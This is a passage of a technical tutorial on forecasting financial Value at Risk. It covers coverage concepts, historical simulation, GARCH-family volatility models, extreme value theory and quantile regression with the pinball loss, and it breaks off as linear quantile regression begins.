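# Forecasting Value at Risk with distribution-free, parametric and quantile-regression methods, and testing the coverage of the forecasts

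## What a Value at Risk forecast promises

Value at Risk (VaR) measures how much a portfolio could lose over a fixed period, such as a day or two weeks, leaving aside a small share of very bad outcomes. Banks, funds and other institutions forecast it to set trading limits, report risk and work out how much capital to hold. If a bank puts its one-day 99% VaR at 10 million dollars, it expects to lose more than that on one day in a hundred, assuming its positions don't change during the day.

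Write $L_t$ for the loss on day $t$, counting a loss as a positive number and a gain as a negative one. The VaR forecast for day $t$ uses only what the forecaster knows at the end of day $t-1$, and it should satisfy

$$\Pr(L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t \mid \text{information at the end of day } t-1) = \alpha,$$

where α is the intended exceedance probability. VaR is therefore an upper quantile of the loss, and 99% VaR has α = 1%. Many papers work with returns instead, so that losses are negative and VaR sits in the lower tail, and some of them write "1% VaR" for what others call 99% VaR. The number is the same apart from its sign.

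VaR marks where the tail of large losses begins, but doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point are. Two trading books can both have a 99% VaR of $10 million even if one loses $11 million on a typical bad day and the other loses $60 million. Expected shortfall (ES) captures this difference because it is the average loss when the loss exceeds VaR. As Ye, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting*, the Basel capital standard for banks has moved from 99% VaR to 97.5% ES. However, ES is harder to evaluate because no scoring function for ES alone singles out the true value.

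An exceedance is a day on which the realised loss is larger than the forecast VaR. Marking each exceedance with a one and every other day with a zero gives the hit sequence,

$$I_t = 1 \text{ if } L_t > \mathrm{VaR}_t, \qquad I_t = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If a 99% VaR forecast is correct, losses should exceed it on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. Most checks of a VaR forecast use only a sequence of ones, for days when the loss exceeded the VaR, and zeros, for all other days. The positions of the ones in this sequence matter a good deal.

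### Right on average, wrong when it matters

Suppose that a portfolio's daily losses are normally distributed with mean zero. Over 1,000 trading days, about four years, the standard deviation is 1% of the portfolio's value on 900 calm days and 3% during a turbulent stretch of 100 days, about five months. A forecaster who ignores this difference can still get the overall rate of losses beyond the bound right, at 1% of days, by setting the bound at 3.85% every day.

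| | Calm days | Turbulent days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correct 99% VaR | 2.33% | 6.98% | 2.79% on average |
| Constant bound | 3.85% | 3.85% | 3.85% |
| Daily chance of exceeding the constant bound | 0.006% | 10% | 1% |
| Expected exceedances | 0.05 | 9.95 | 10 |

Ten exceedances in 1,000 days is the number expected from a 99% VaR. But nearly all ten fall in the five turbulent months, when the bound is 45% too low. In any turbulent week, the chance of at least one exceedance is about 41%, compared with 5% for a correct bound. During the calm years the bound is much too high, so the bank holds capital against losses it has almost no chance of making.

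The constant bound holds with the intended probability on average over all days, a property called marginal coverage, or unconditional coverage in econometrics. The bound lacks conditional coverage, which requires it to hold with the intended probability given what the forecaster knew beforehand. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, describes this stricter standard as a VaR that is correct every day, not just on average. Pritsker doubts that any method will meet it exactly, but asks that the estimate at least rise when risk appears to rise. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticized most of the literature for testing only unconditional coverage while assuming a constant variance that the data clearly did not have. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, warned bank supervisors that a test that only counts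 exceedances will pass inaccurate models.

An interval can also reach its target coverage on average while most of its misses are on the loss side, the only side that VaR concerns. Aich, Aich and Jain (2025), in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)*, built two-sided 95% intervals for daily returns on thirteen financial series. One of their methods covered 95.23% of days for the S&P 500, 95.37% for Bitcoin and 94.27% for gold. They warn that good coverage of the whole interval does not ensure calibration in the lower tail, where the losses are.

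The phrase "conditional coverage" has different meanings in two literatures. Marginal coverage requires $E[I_t] = \alpha$, and conditional coverage requires $E[I_t \mid G_{t-1}] = \alpha$ for some body of earlier information $G_{t-1}$. The two meanings differ in what $G_{t-1}$ contains. Christoffersen's test, in the version that Lopez applies to VaR, conditions on past exceedances. It checks that exceedances occur at the right rate and that an exceedance today does not change the probability of one tomorrow. The literature on conformal prediction, a family of distribution-free methods, usually conditions on covariates, which are the predictors the forecaster feeds into the model.

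A forecast can satisfy the first requirement and badly fail the second. Suppose the same 100 turbulent days are scattered at random through the four years, and they are days of scheduled economic announcements. Exceedances of the constant bound then show no tendency to follow one another, so the hit sequence looks faultless. But the announcement dates are known in advance, and the chance of an exceedance is 10% on those days and almost nil on any other.

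Covariate-conditional coverage is also very hard to achieve. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that if a covariate varies continuously, a method that guarantees coverage at each of its values, whatever the distribution of the data, must return an interval of infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. This is because a finite sample will almost never contain the exact covariate value in question, so the data cannot rule out extreme outcomes at that value. To get a useful bound, a forecaster has to accept approximate conditional coverage, accept coverage within broad groups of days, or make assumptions about how losses behave.

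### Why losses are hard to bound

Three features of financial losses cause most of the difficulty in forecasting Value at Risk. The first is volatility clustering, the tendency of large price moves to follow large moves, in either direction, and of quiet days to follow quiet days. Past moves help predict the size of the next move but are of almost no use in predicting its direction. *Revisiting Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on five-minute returns of S&P 500 futures in which the autocorrelation of absolute returns started above 0.1 and stayed positive for at least 100 steps. When a bound does not move with volatility, clustering concentrates exceedances in bad months.

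Losses also have heavy tails, so extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. According to a list of regularities that the mathematician Rama Cont published in 2001, the probability of a return beyond some size $x$ falls roughly as a power, $x^{-k}$, with $k$ between two and five for most data sets. If $k$ is three, doubling the threshold makes an exceedance eight times rarer, whereas under a normal distribution, doubling the 99% quantile makes it about 6,000 times rarer. Cont also reports that the tails stay heavy, though less so, after adjusting for volatility clustering. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues tested all eleven of Cont's regularities on ten heavily traded US stocks over 103 trading days in 2018 and 2019. They found clear support for eight, weak support for one and none for two. Their sample is small and covers only trading within the day, so it is better evidence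 of whether the regularities still hold than of the size of a one-day VaR.

Portfolios and the markets they trade in also change over time. According to the same paper, the median gap between trades averaged 23.1 seconds in a 1993–98 sample of 30 large US stocks, but was 22 microseconds for Microsoft in the paper's own data. Such changes make it hard to choose how much past data to use. A year of data contains only two or three losses in the worst 1%, too few to estimate a quantile precisely. Ten years contain about 25, but many of them come from market conditions that no longer hold.

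Clustering and change both violate a property on which distribution-free methods rely. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

$$(L_1, \ldots, L_n) \overset{d}{=} (L_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, L_{\sigma(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma,$$

where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeable observations may depend on one another, but the dependence cannot favour any particular order, so yesterday's loss must be exactly as informative about today's as a loss from last year. Volatility clustering means that it is more informative.

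Ye and colleagues illustrate the point with a series of about 500 losses that includes a crisis. The correlation between one day's squared return and the next day's is 0.31 in the original order and −0.01 after a random shuffle. Shuffling does not change the histogram, so a method that uses only the histogram cannot distinguish the two series.

### Historical simulation

The simplest VaR forecast uses just that histogram. In historical simulation, the forecaster works out what today's portfolio would have lost on each of the past $N$ days, sorts these losses and takes the one at the rank set by α. With 500 past days and α = 1%, this is roughly the fifth largest loss, the rule Lopez uses. Pritsker, with 250 days, takes the third largest.

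If losses were exchangeable and had no ties, the next loss would be equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks among itself and the 500 losses before it. It would therefore exceed the fifth largest past loss with probability 5/501, or 0.998%, which is very close to the intended 1%. This result does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so it holds even when losses have heavy tails. That explains much of the method's appeal to banks.

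Löfdahl Grelsson (2026), in *On the modeling assumptions of Historical Simulation for Value-at-Risk*, shows that historical simulation depends on a model, although people often call it model-free. To replay a past day on today's portfolio, the forecaster has to decide what "the same move" means. Say an interest rate once rose from 1% to 1.2% and now stands at 4%. Repeating the absolute change gives 4.2%, and repeating the relative change gives 4.8%. Löfdahl Grelsson proves that the first choice amounts to assuming that volatility does not depend on the level of the rate, and the second to assuming that it grows in proportion to the level. In either case the method is sound only if the moves, divided by their assumed volatility, are independent draws from one distribution, which a forecaster can and should test.

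When losses cluster, a VaR bound from historical simulation reacts slowly because every day in the window has the same weight. Pritsker's main example is the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. For a portfolio holding the S&P 500, a 250-day historical simulation gave essentially the same 99% VaR on the day after the crash as on the day itself. This VaR was the third-largest loss in the window. The crash became the largest, so the loss that had ranked second moved to third, and it was nearly equal to the loss it replaced. At the 95% level, losses exceeded VaR on 7 of the 21 trading days that October, when about one was expected. A portfolio that had bet against the index made an enormous gain in the crash, and its estimated VaR did not rise until the market partly recovered. Large losses also keep the bound high until they leave the window, and it can then drop on a day when nothing has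 happened.

Pritsker also measured how often historical simulation misses a rise in risk. In a standard model of clustering, a large move today raises tomorrow's variance. If variance starts at its long-run average, any move larger than one standard deviation should raise VaR. Such moves happen on about 32% of days. Historical simulation can raise its VaR estimate only after a loss exceeds the current estimate, which happens on 1% of days if the 99% VaR is correct.

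Most of the missed increases are small, but they accumulate. Pritsker simulated 200 years of daily exchange rates from such models, so the true VaR was known for every day. Losses exceeded the 99% bound on 1.5% of days. In a single year that would mean about four exceedances instead of two or three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Yet in one two-year period for the British pound, the true VaR was 40% to 100% above the estimate for about fifty consecutive trading days.

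### Calibration first, then sharpness

A bank could avoid nearly all exceedances by issuing an enormous bound, but the bound would be useless. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) gave the aim its usual wording, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. For VaR, calibration means that exceedances occur with the intended probability, and the sharpest forecast is the tightest bound that is still calibrated. Calibration comes first because any forecaster can issue a tight bound by setting it too low.

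Gneiting and colleagues' leading example comes from weather forecasting and applies directly to losses. Each day's loss is normal with mean μ and variance 1, where μ is itself drawn daily from a standard normal distribution. An ideal forecaster knows μ. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record, in which losses are normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The climatological 99% bound is 3.29 every day, while the ideal bound is μ + 2.33, which averages 2.33. Losses exceed each bound on 1% of days. Gneiting and colleagues ran a standard calibration check on 10,000 simulated outcomes and could not tell the two forecasters apart with it. The forecasters do differ in sharpness, because the ideal bound is 29% lower on average.

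The portfolio with calm and turbulent days shows the same gain from better information. A bound that follows volatility averages 2.79%, against 3.85% for the constant bound, and it cuts the chance of an exceedance on a turbulent day from 10% to 1%.

Gneiting and colleagues only conjectured the link between sharpness and ideal forecasts. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) proves it for a strong form of calibration, in which outcomes follow the forecast distribution across all the occasions when the forecaster issues it. Among forecasts calibrated in this way, the one with the lowest expected penalty is also the sharpest. Both forecasters in the weather example meet this condition, so it is safe to prefer the sharper one. The proof does not cover VaR forecasts that merely have the right number of exceedances, so the sharper of two such forecasts may not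 be the better one.

Four families of methods are meant to improve on historical simulation. Variance models such as GARCH forecast tomorrow's volatility from recent moves and scale the bound to match. Extreme value theory estimates the far tail by fitting a curve to only the largest losses. Quantile regression estimates the bound directly from past losses and other predictors. Conformal calibration corrects a bound produced by another method, using an order statistic of that bound's past errors.

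## Forecasting the tail from a variance model and extreme value theory

To overcome the slow reaction of historical simulation, a forecaster can predict tomorrow's volatility and scale the bound to match. The starting point is to split each day's loss into a predictable part and a surprise:

$$L_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t z_t.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the expected loss and $\sigma_t$ is the volatility (the standard deviation of the loss). The forecaster works out both at the end of day $t-1$. The standardised surprise $z_t$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's central assumption is that the surprises are independent draws from a single distribution. If $q$ is the level that $z_t$ exceeds with probability α, then

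$$\mathrm{VaR}_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t\, q.$$

The loss exceeds this bound exactly when $z_t$ exceeds $q$. Because $z_t$ is independent of earlier losses, this happens with probability α whether the previous week was calm or included a crash. A correct model of this kind therefore has conditional coverage given all past losses, unlike historical simulation. But the forecaster needs both a good $\sigma_t$ and a good $q$, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

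### GARCH

The most common forecast of $\sigma_t$ comes from GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. (Heteroskedasticity means variance that changes.) Robert Engle proposed the original model, ARCH, in 1982, with a variance that depends on recent squared surprises. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past variances to the equation. With one lag of each, the model is GARCH(1,1):

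$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + a\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + b\,\sigma_{t-1}^2, \qquad \varepsilon_{t-1} = L_{t-1} - \mu_{t-1}.$$

The constant ω keeps the variance above zero. The coefficient $a$ sets how strongly the variance responds to yesterday's squared surprise, and $b$ sets how much of yesterday's variance carries over. Repeatedly substituting the equation for past variances gives today's variance as a constant plus a weighted sum of all past squared surprises, where the weight is multiplied by $b$ for each day further back.

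Suppose that ω = 0.02, $a$ = 0.08 and $b$ = 0.90, with losses in percent and an expected loss of zero. Yesterday's variance was 1 and the portfolio lost 3%. Then

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.02 + 0.08 \times 9 + 0.90 \times 1 = 1.64,$$

so σ rises from 1% to 1.28% overnight. If $a + b$ is below 1, the variance has a long-run average of $\omega/(1-a-b)$, which is 1 in this example. The expected gap between the variance and that average shrinks by 2% a day, so half of the jump should be gone after about 34 trading days.

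To choose ω, $a$ and $b$, the forecaster uses maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed losses most probable. With normal surprises, this means minimising

$$\sum_t \left( \log \sigma_t^2 + \frac{\varepsilon_t^2}{\sigma_t^2} \right).$$

Given trial parameter values and a starting variance, the GARCH equation generates each day's variance in turn. An optimiser adjusts the parameter values until the sum stops falling. On a day with a 3% loss, a variance forecast of 1 adds 9 to the sum, while a forecast of 4 adds only 3.6. On a day with a 0.5% loss, the same two forecasts add 0.25 and 1.4. The best fit therefore has high variance on days with large gains or losses and low variance on other days.

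Real surprises are not normally distributed. Estimates that assume normality still converge on the true values as the sample grows, provided the equations for the mean and variance are right, as Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle (1993) note in *On the Relation between the Expected Value and the Volatility*. A forecaster can therefore use the normal distribution to estimate $\sigma_t$ and a different one to find $q$.

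### From volatility to VaR

If the surprises are normal, the 99% quantile is 2.33, and the 99% VaR in the example is 2.33 × 1.28% = 2.98%. The usual heavy-tailed alternative is Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom ν fall. With ν = 5, its 99% quantile is 3.36. Its variance is ν/(ν − 2) = 5/3, but the surprises in the model must have variance 1. The forecaster therefore multiplies the quantile by $\sqrt{(\nu-2)/\nu}$, as in the VaR formula in *Adaptive Conformal Inference for computing Market Risk Measures* (Fantazzini, 2024). This lowers the quantile to 2.61 and gives a VaR of 3.34%. Omitting the factor, which is an easy mistake, would give a VaR of 4.31%.

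Heavy tails raise the bound at 99% but lower it at 95%, where the normal quantile is 1.64 and the rescaled Student-t quantile is 1.56. With the variance held fixed, a heavy-tailed distribution has more very large surprises and more small ones, and fewer of moderate size. If the surprises follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, losses will exceed a normal 99% bound on 1.5% of days, and a normal 95% bound on only 4.4%.

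Real data show the same pattern. In *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, McNeil and Frey (1999) made daily forecasts for two stock indices, BMW shares, the dollar–pound exchange rate and gold, refitting their models each day on the previous 1,000 days. When the model assumed normal errors, BMW losses exceeded the 95% bound on 210 days when 257 were expected, and the 99% bound on 86 days when 51 were expected. Across the five series, losses exceeded the normal 99% bound on 1.3% to 1.7% of days.

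A wrong error distribution therefore produces the wrong number of exceedances, often too few at 95% and too many at 99%. The exceedances need not cluster, because the volatility forecast may still be good. A bank that checks only its 95% VaR could conclude that its model is cautious when its 99% VaR is too low. Donoiu and Anghel (2026), in *Market Risk Estimation Using GARCH Models, AI and Hybrid Metamodels*, forecast 95% VaR for 30 stocks and indices with four GARCH-family models. On average, losses exceeded the VaR forecasts on about 3.8% of days instead of 5%. A normal error distribution could explain part of such a gap, though probably not all of it. The result is not evidence that the same models would be cautious further out in the tail.

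### Letting losses count for more than gains

The GARCH equation squares the unexpected part of the return, so a surprise gain of 3% raises tomorrow's variance as much as a surprise loss of 3%. This is wrong for stock markets, where research going back to Fischer Black in 1976, cited by Nelson (1991) in *Conditional Heteroskedasticity in Asset Returns*, found a negative correlation between current returns and future volatility. One explanation is that a fall in the share price raises a company's debt relative to its equity, which makes the shares riskier. Another, from Glosten and colleagues, is that if bad news lowers expected profits without changing their variance, there is more variance per dollar of share price.

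The GJR model, which takes its name from the initials of Glosten and colleagues, has an extra coefficient for one sign of surprise. With losses as positive numbers, it is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \left(a + g\,\mathbf{1}[\varepsilon_{t-1} > 0]\right)\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + b\,\sigma_{t-1}^2,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 after a loss and 0 after a gain. Take $a$ = 0.03 and $g$ = 0.10, which average out to the earlier reaction of 0.08 if gains and losses are equally likely. After a 3% loss, σ becomes 1.45% and the Student-t VaR is 3.77%. After a 3% gain, they are 1.09% and 2.84%. Symmetric GARCH gives 3.34% in both cases, which is too low after the loss and too high after the gain. (Glosten and colleagues' own indicator marks gains, so their extra coefficient is negative. Anyone comparing estimates from different software should check which convention applies.)

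Nelson's exponential GARCH, or EGARCH, models the logarithm of the variance instead:

$$\log \sigma_t^2 = \omega + b \log \sigma_{t-1}^2 + a\,|z_{t-1}| + g\, z_{t-1}.$$

A positive $g$ again gives losses more weight than gains. The variance is positive whatever the coefficients, so the optimiser needs no constraints on them. In monthly US stock returns from 1951 to 1989, Glosten and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.257 on squared negative surprises and −0.083 on squared positive ones. With a negative coefficient, a large enough gain would produce a negative variance, so they also fitted models in logarithms.

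Glosten and colleagues used a test by Engle and Victor Ng to check whether a variance equation misses an asymmetry. The test regresses the squared standardised residuals, the estimates of $z_t^2$, on an indicator for whether the previous surprise was negative. If the variance equation is right, the indicator should not predict them. Plain GARCH failed this test on the monthly data, and so did the model that added only the asymmetric term. The first model to pass also included interest rates and separate volatility levels for January and October. Adding an asymmetric term therefore does not guarantee that a model captures the asymmetry.

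An asymmetric term may also do little for average coverage. In Donoiu and Anghel's study, the average exceedance rate was 3.85% for plain GARCH and between 3.79% and 3.83% for the three asymmetric variants. The term mainly changes which days have a high bound, and an average rate does not measure that.

### Filtered historical simulation

Instead of assuming a distribution for the surprises, a forecaster can use the ones that have already happened. After fitting a GARCH model, the forecaster divides each past surprise by the volatility estimate for that day,

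$$\hat z_s = \frac{L_s - \hat\mu_s}{\hat\sigma_s},$$

and takes $q$ from the sorted list of these standardised residuals. With 1,000 residuals and α = 1%, that is roughly the tenth largest. Multiplying by today's volatility gives the VaR. This is filtered historical simulation, which McNeil and Frey credit to a 1998 paper by Giovanni Barone-Adesi and two co-authors.

Filtering changes which past losses count as extreme. A 3% loss on a day when volatility was 1% has a residual of 3, which corresponds to a loss of 3.84% at today's volatility of 1.28%. A 3% loss during a crisis, when volatility was 3%, has a residual of 1 and corresponds to a loss of 1.28% today. Plain historical simulation treats the two days as identical. The filtered bound also rises the morning after a crash, even if the sorted list of residuals hardly changes, because $\sigma_t$ has risen.

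The residuals keep any skewness and heavy tails in the data. If they are close to independent draws from one distribution, the ranking argument for historical simulation applies to them far better than to raw losses. The argument still holds only approximately, because the forecaster has estimated the volatilities from the same data.

However, an empirical quantile that far into the tail is imprecise. If the residuals follow the Student-t distribution from the example, the estimate of $q$ from 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.22, or 9% of its value, and with 250 residuals the standard error doubles. For 99.9% VaR, the quantile estimated from 1,000 residuals depends on only the largest one or two, and the method can never produce a quantile larger than the largest residual so far. Barone-Adesi and co-authors had 13 years of daily data. McNeil and Frey think the method may work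 well with samples of that size, but they recommend fitting a curve to the tail for smaller ones.

### Peaks over threshold

In the peaks-over-threshold method, the forecaster picks a high threshold $u$, keeps only the observations above it, and models the amounts by which they exceed $u$, called the excesses. Extreme value theory gives the expected shape of the distribution of these excesses.

Take a tail in which the probability of exceeding $x$ falls as a power, $x^{-k}$. Given that an observation is above $u$, the probability that it exceeds $u$ by more than $y$ is

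$$\frac{(u+y)^{-k}}{u^{-k}} = \left(1 + \frac{y}{u}\right)^{-k}.$$

This is a case of the generalised Pareto distribution, for which the probability of an excess greater than $y$ is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

with shape ξ = 1/$k$ and scale β = $u/k$. An exponential tail has no memory, so its excesses are exponential at every threshold. That is the same formula in the limit as ξ goes to zero. A negative ξ describes a tail that ends at a finite maximum.

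Most distributions follow none of these forms exactly, but they come closer as the threshold rises. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan from the mid-1970s shows that for a wide class of distributions, the largest gap between the true distribution of the excesses and a generalised Pareto distribution shrinks to zero as $u$ approaches the upper end of the data's range. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) note in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method* that this class includes essentially all the common continuous distributions in risk management. Intuitively, the limit is generalised Pareto because if the shape of the excesses converges as the threshold rises, the limiting shape must stay the same when the threshold rises further, and generalised Pareto distributions have this property. Moving from $u$ to a higher threshold $v$ leaves ξ unchanged and changes the scale to $\beta + \xi(v-u)$.

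*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares the result to the central limit theorem, which also yields one family of distributions from very different starting points. The paper also points out that a statistical guarantee always requires extra assumptions where there are no data. Here the assumption is that the Pareto shape already holds at the chosen threshold and continues beyond the largest observation.

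The quantile formula follows in two steps. The share of observations above the threshold, $N_u/n$, estimates the probability of exceeding $u$, and the fitted Pareto curve estimates the probability of going further. Setting the product of the two equal to α and solving gives

$$\hat q = u + \frac{\hat\beta}{\hat\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{N_u/n}\right)^{-\hat\xi} - 1\right],$$

which is valid only when α is smaller than $N_u/n$.

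### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, the fit includes observations from the middle of the distribution, where the Pareto shape doesn't hold, and the estimate is biased. If it is too high, few observations remain and the estimate is noisy. In Embrechts and colleagues' main example, only 109 of 2,167 large Danish fire insurance losses exceed the threshold of 10 million kroner. The 99% quantile is estimated at 27.3 million, with a 95% confidence interval that is wide despite the large sample, from 23.3 to 33.1 million.

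Embrechts and colleagues recommend a plot of the mean excess, which is the average amount by which observations above $v$ exceed it, against $v$. For a generalised Pareto tail with ξ below 1, the mean excess is

$$\frac{\beta + \xi(v-u)}{1-\xi},$$

a straight line in $v$. The forecaster looks for a threshold beyond which the plot is roughly straight, ignoring the far right, where each average rests on a handful of points. It also helps to refit the model at many thresholds and see whether the estimates stay put. If the tail is Pareto above the original threshold, moving higher should change the quantile only through sampling noise. A steady drift in one direction means that the original threshold was too low.

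McNeil and Frey tested sensitivity to the threshold by simulation. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations each from a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and estimated the 99% quantile using different numbers of exceedances. Their method's error was smallest with about 100 exceedances and changed little above about 50. The older Hill estimator, which assumes a pure power law, did well with up to about 70 exceedances and then deteriorated rapidly. The plain empirical quantile was less accurate than either method with a well-chosen number of exceedances. The low sensitivity to the threshold is encouraging, but the simulation used independent data from a smooth distribution, and estimates from real residuals could easily be more sensitive.

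### McNeil and Frey's two steps

Fitting a Pareto tail to raw losses gives a bound that barely moves from day to day. This can be useful for estimating a once-in-five-years loss for a stress scenario, but it makes a poor daily VaR. McNeil and Frey saw that in turbulent periods, losses exceeded such a bound several times in a row. Volatility clustering also violates the fit's assumption that excesses are independent.

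Their solution, which a journal published in 2000, combines the two models:

1. Fit a GARCH model by maximum likelihood with normal errors, whether or not the errors are normal. Forecast $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, and compute the standardised residuals.
2. Check that the residuals look independent, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest of them, and use the quantile formula to find $q$. The VaR is $\mu_t + \sigma_t q$.

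To continue the example, suppose that 5% of the residuals exceed a threshold of 1.6, and that the fitted shape is 0.2 and the scale 0.55. Then

$$\hat q = 1.6 + \frac{0.55}{0.2}\left[\left(\frac{0.01}{0.05}\right)^{-0.2} - 1\right] = 2.64,$$

and the 99% VaR is 2.64 × 1.28% = 3.39%. This is close to the Student-t figure of 3.34%, and for good reason. A Student-t tail with ν degrees of freedom has a Pareto shape of 1/ν, which is 0.2 when ν is 5.

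The two approaches differ more when the tails are asymmetric, since the Student-t distribution in the example is symmetric. In an S&P example, McNeil and Frey found a shape parameter of 0.224 for losses and −0.096 for gains, which put the 99% quantile at 2.93 for losses and 2.34 for gains. The Student-t fit used the same shape for both tails, and in this case it underestimated the losses and overestimated the gains.

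Their test covered five series at the 95%, 99% and 99.5% levels, and in none of the 15 cases was the number of exceedances far enough from the expected number to reject the two-step method. The same test rejected normal errors in 11 cases and a Pareto tail fitted to raw losses in three, but it never rejected Student-t errors. The two-step method was usually closer to the expected number, so the results favour it over Student-t errors, though much less decisively than over normal ones. The data end in the 1990s, and more recent comparisons include many other methods.

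The shape estimate is the weak point because it is imprecise. McNeil and Frey's estimate of 0.224 came from 100 exceedances and had a standard error of 0.122, so a 95% interval runs from about zero, which implies an exponential tail, to 0.46, which implies an extremely heavy one. The 1,000 residuals in the example would supply only 50 exceedances, and the standard error would be about 0.17. The table shows how the example's VaR changes with the shape when everything else stays fixed.

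| Shape ξ | 99% VaR | 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.18% | 4.80% |
| 0.2 | 3.39% | 6.23% |
| 0.4 | 3.64% | 8.71% |

In practice the swings are somewhat smaller, because fits with a higher shape parameter tend to have a lower scale parameter. The method is fairly robust at 99% but much less so at 99.9%, where the forecast depends mainly on the shape parameter, which the data barely determine.

The two steps also extend to horizons longer than a day, for which GARCH has no simple formula. McNeil and Frey simulated 1,000 future paths by drawing past residuals at random, replacing any from the tails with draws from the fitted Pareto distributions, and putting the results through the GARCH equation. They found that this worked better than the common shortcut of multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of the number of days. The Pareto step also works without a GARCH model, and some conformal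 methods apply it to the errors of other forecasting models.

### Structural breaks, failed fits and short samples

A GARCH model adapts to changes in volatility, but only around a fixed long-run average. Suppose that the true daily variance jumps permanently from 1 to 4 while the forecaster keeps the coefficients from the example. Large surprises push the forecast up within weeks, but the old coefficients hold it back, and it settles at an average of

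$$\frac{0.02 + 0.08 \times 4}{1 - 0.90} = 3.4.$$

The volatility forecast is then about 8% too low until the forecaster refits the model. If the variance instead falls to 0.25, the variance forecast settles at 0.4, and the volatility forecast is 26% too high. Refitting on a window that spans the break only partly fixes the error, because the model has a single long-run average for two periods with different average variances. The break often pushes the estimate of $a + b$ towards 1, so that volatility seems to have almost no average to return to.

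Breaks tend to show up as a run of exceedances after volatility has shifted upwards, or as a long stretch with none after it has shifted downwards. The variance of the residuals also stays above or below 1 for months. If the variance equation instead reacts too slowly or too quickly, large residuals help to predict the size of the next ones. McNeil and Frey checked for this by plotting the autocorrelations of the absolute residuals and found no serious autocorrelation in the periods they examined.

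Sometimes the optimiser finds no solution. Fantazzini fitted GARCH(1,1) with Student-t errors to 4,000 crypto-assets, and the fit failed to converge for 96 of them, mostly assets with extreme price swings or fewer than 1,000 days of data. More complex versions failed so much more often that Fantazzini dropped them. Glosten and colleagues, using 39 years of monthly stock-index data, could not get one extension of their best model to converge "even with great effort". A failure is worse if the software returns the last values it tried instead of an error message. Warning signs include coefficients stuck at the edge of their permitted range, estimates that depend on the starting values, and a VaR that jumps when one more day enters the sample. A bank that refits every day needs a rule for what to use when a fit fails.

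Among the crypto-assets for which the model converged, losses exceeded the 99% bound on an average of 1.27% of days. The group with the largest market value averaged 0.88%, while the smallest assets had far too many exceedances. These averages may make the model look better than it is, because they leave out the assets on which it failed completely. Even so, GARCH ranked first for most assets when Fantazzini scored the forecasts with the pinball loss.

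Fantazzini cites simulation studies in which even a basic GARCH model needed 250 to 500 observations for reliable estimates, and more complex models needed more. The Pareto fit to the tail requires still more data, because it uses only the exceedances. The theory behind both steps describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, and for the Pareto fit the threshold must rise as well. With 1,000 days of data and 50 to 100 exceedances, even if every equation is right, a forecaster has no guarantee that the chance of exceeding the bound is 1%.

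## Forecasting the quantile directly by regression

A GARCH forecaster estimates volatility and then converts it into VaR. Quantile regression fits an equation for VaR itself, without modelling volatility. Nobody observes the true VaR, only the loss that follows, so an ordinary regression of VaR has no dependent variable. The forecaster instead needs a penalty that compares the forecast with the realised loss and is smallest, on average, when the forecast is the right quantile.

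### The pinball loss

The pinball loss is such a penalty. ("Loss" here means a penalty for a poor forecast, not money.) For a bound $v$ and a realised loss $L$, it is

$$\rho_\alpha(L, v) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)(L - v) & \text{if } L > v, \\ \alpha\,(v - L) & \text{if } L \le v. \end{cases}$$

With α = 1%, the penalty is 0.99 for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the bound and 0.01 for each dollar by which it falls short.

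Now raise the bound slightly. On days when the loss exceeds it, the penalty falls at the rate 1 − α, and on all other days it rises at the rate α. The expected penalty therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dv}\,E[\rho_\alpha(L, v)] = -(1-\alpha)\Pr(L > v) + \alpha \Pr(L \le v) = \alpha - \Pr(L > v).$$

This slope is negative while the chance of an exceedance is above α, so raising the bound lowers the penalty until that chance falls to α. Raising the bound further increases the penalty. The penalty is therefore smallest where the chance of an exceedance equals α, which is the definition of VaR. This holds for any continuous distribution with a finite mean.

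The same reasoning applies to a sample. With 500 past losses and α = 1%, a constant bound minimizes the total penalty if five losses reach or exceed it, so the fifth largest loss is a solution. Historical simulation is therefore a quantile regression without predictors.

### Linear quantile regression

Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended this way of finding a sample quantile to a linear equation:

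$$\mathrm{VaR}_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{1,t-1} + \dots + \beta_d x_{d,t-1}.$$

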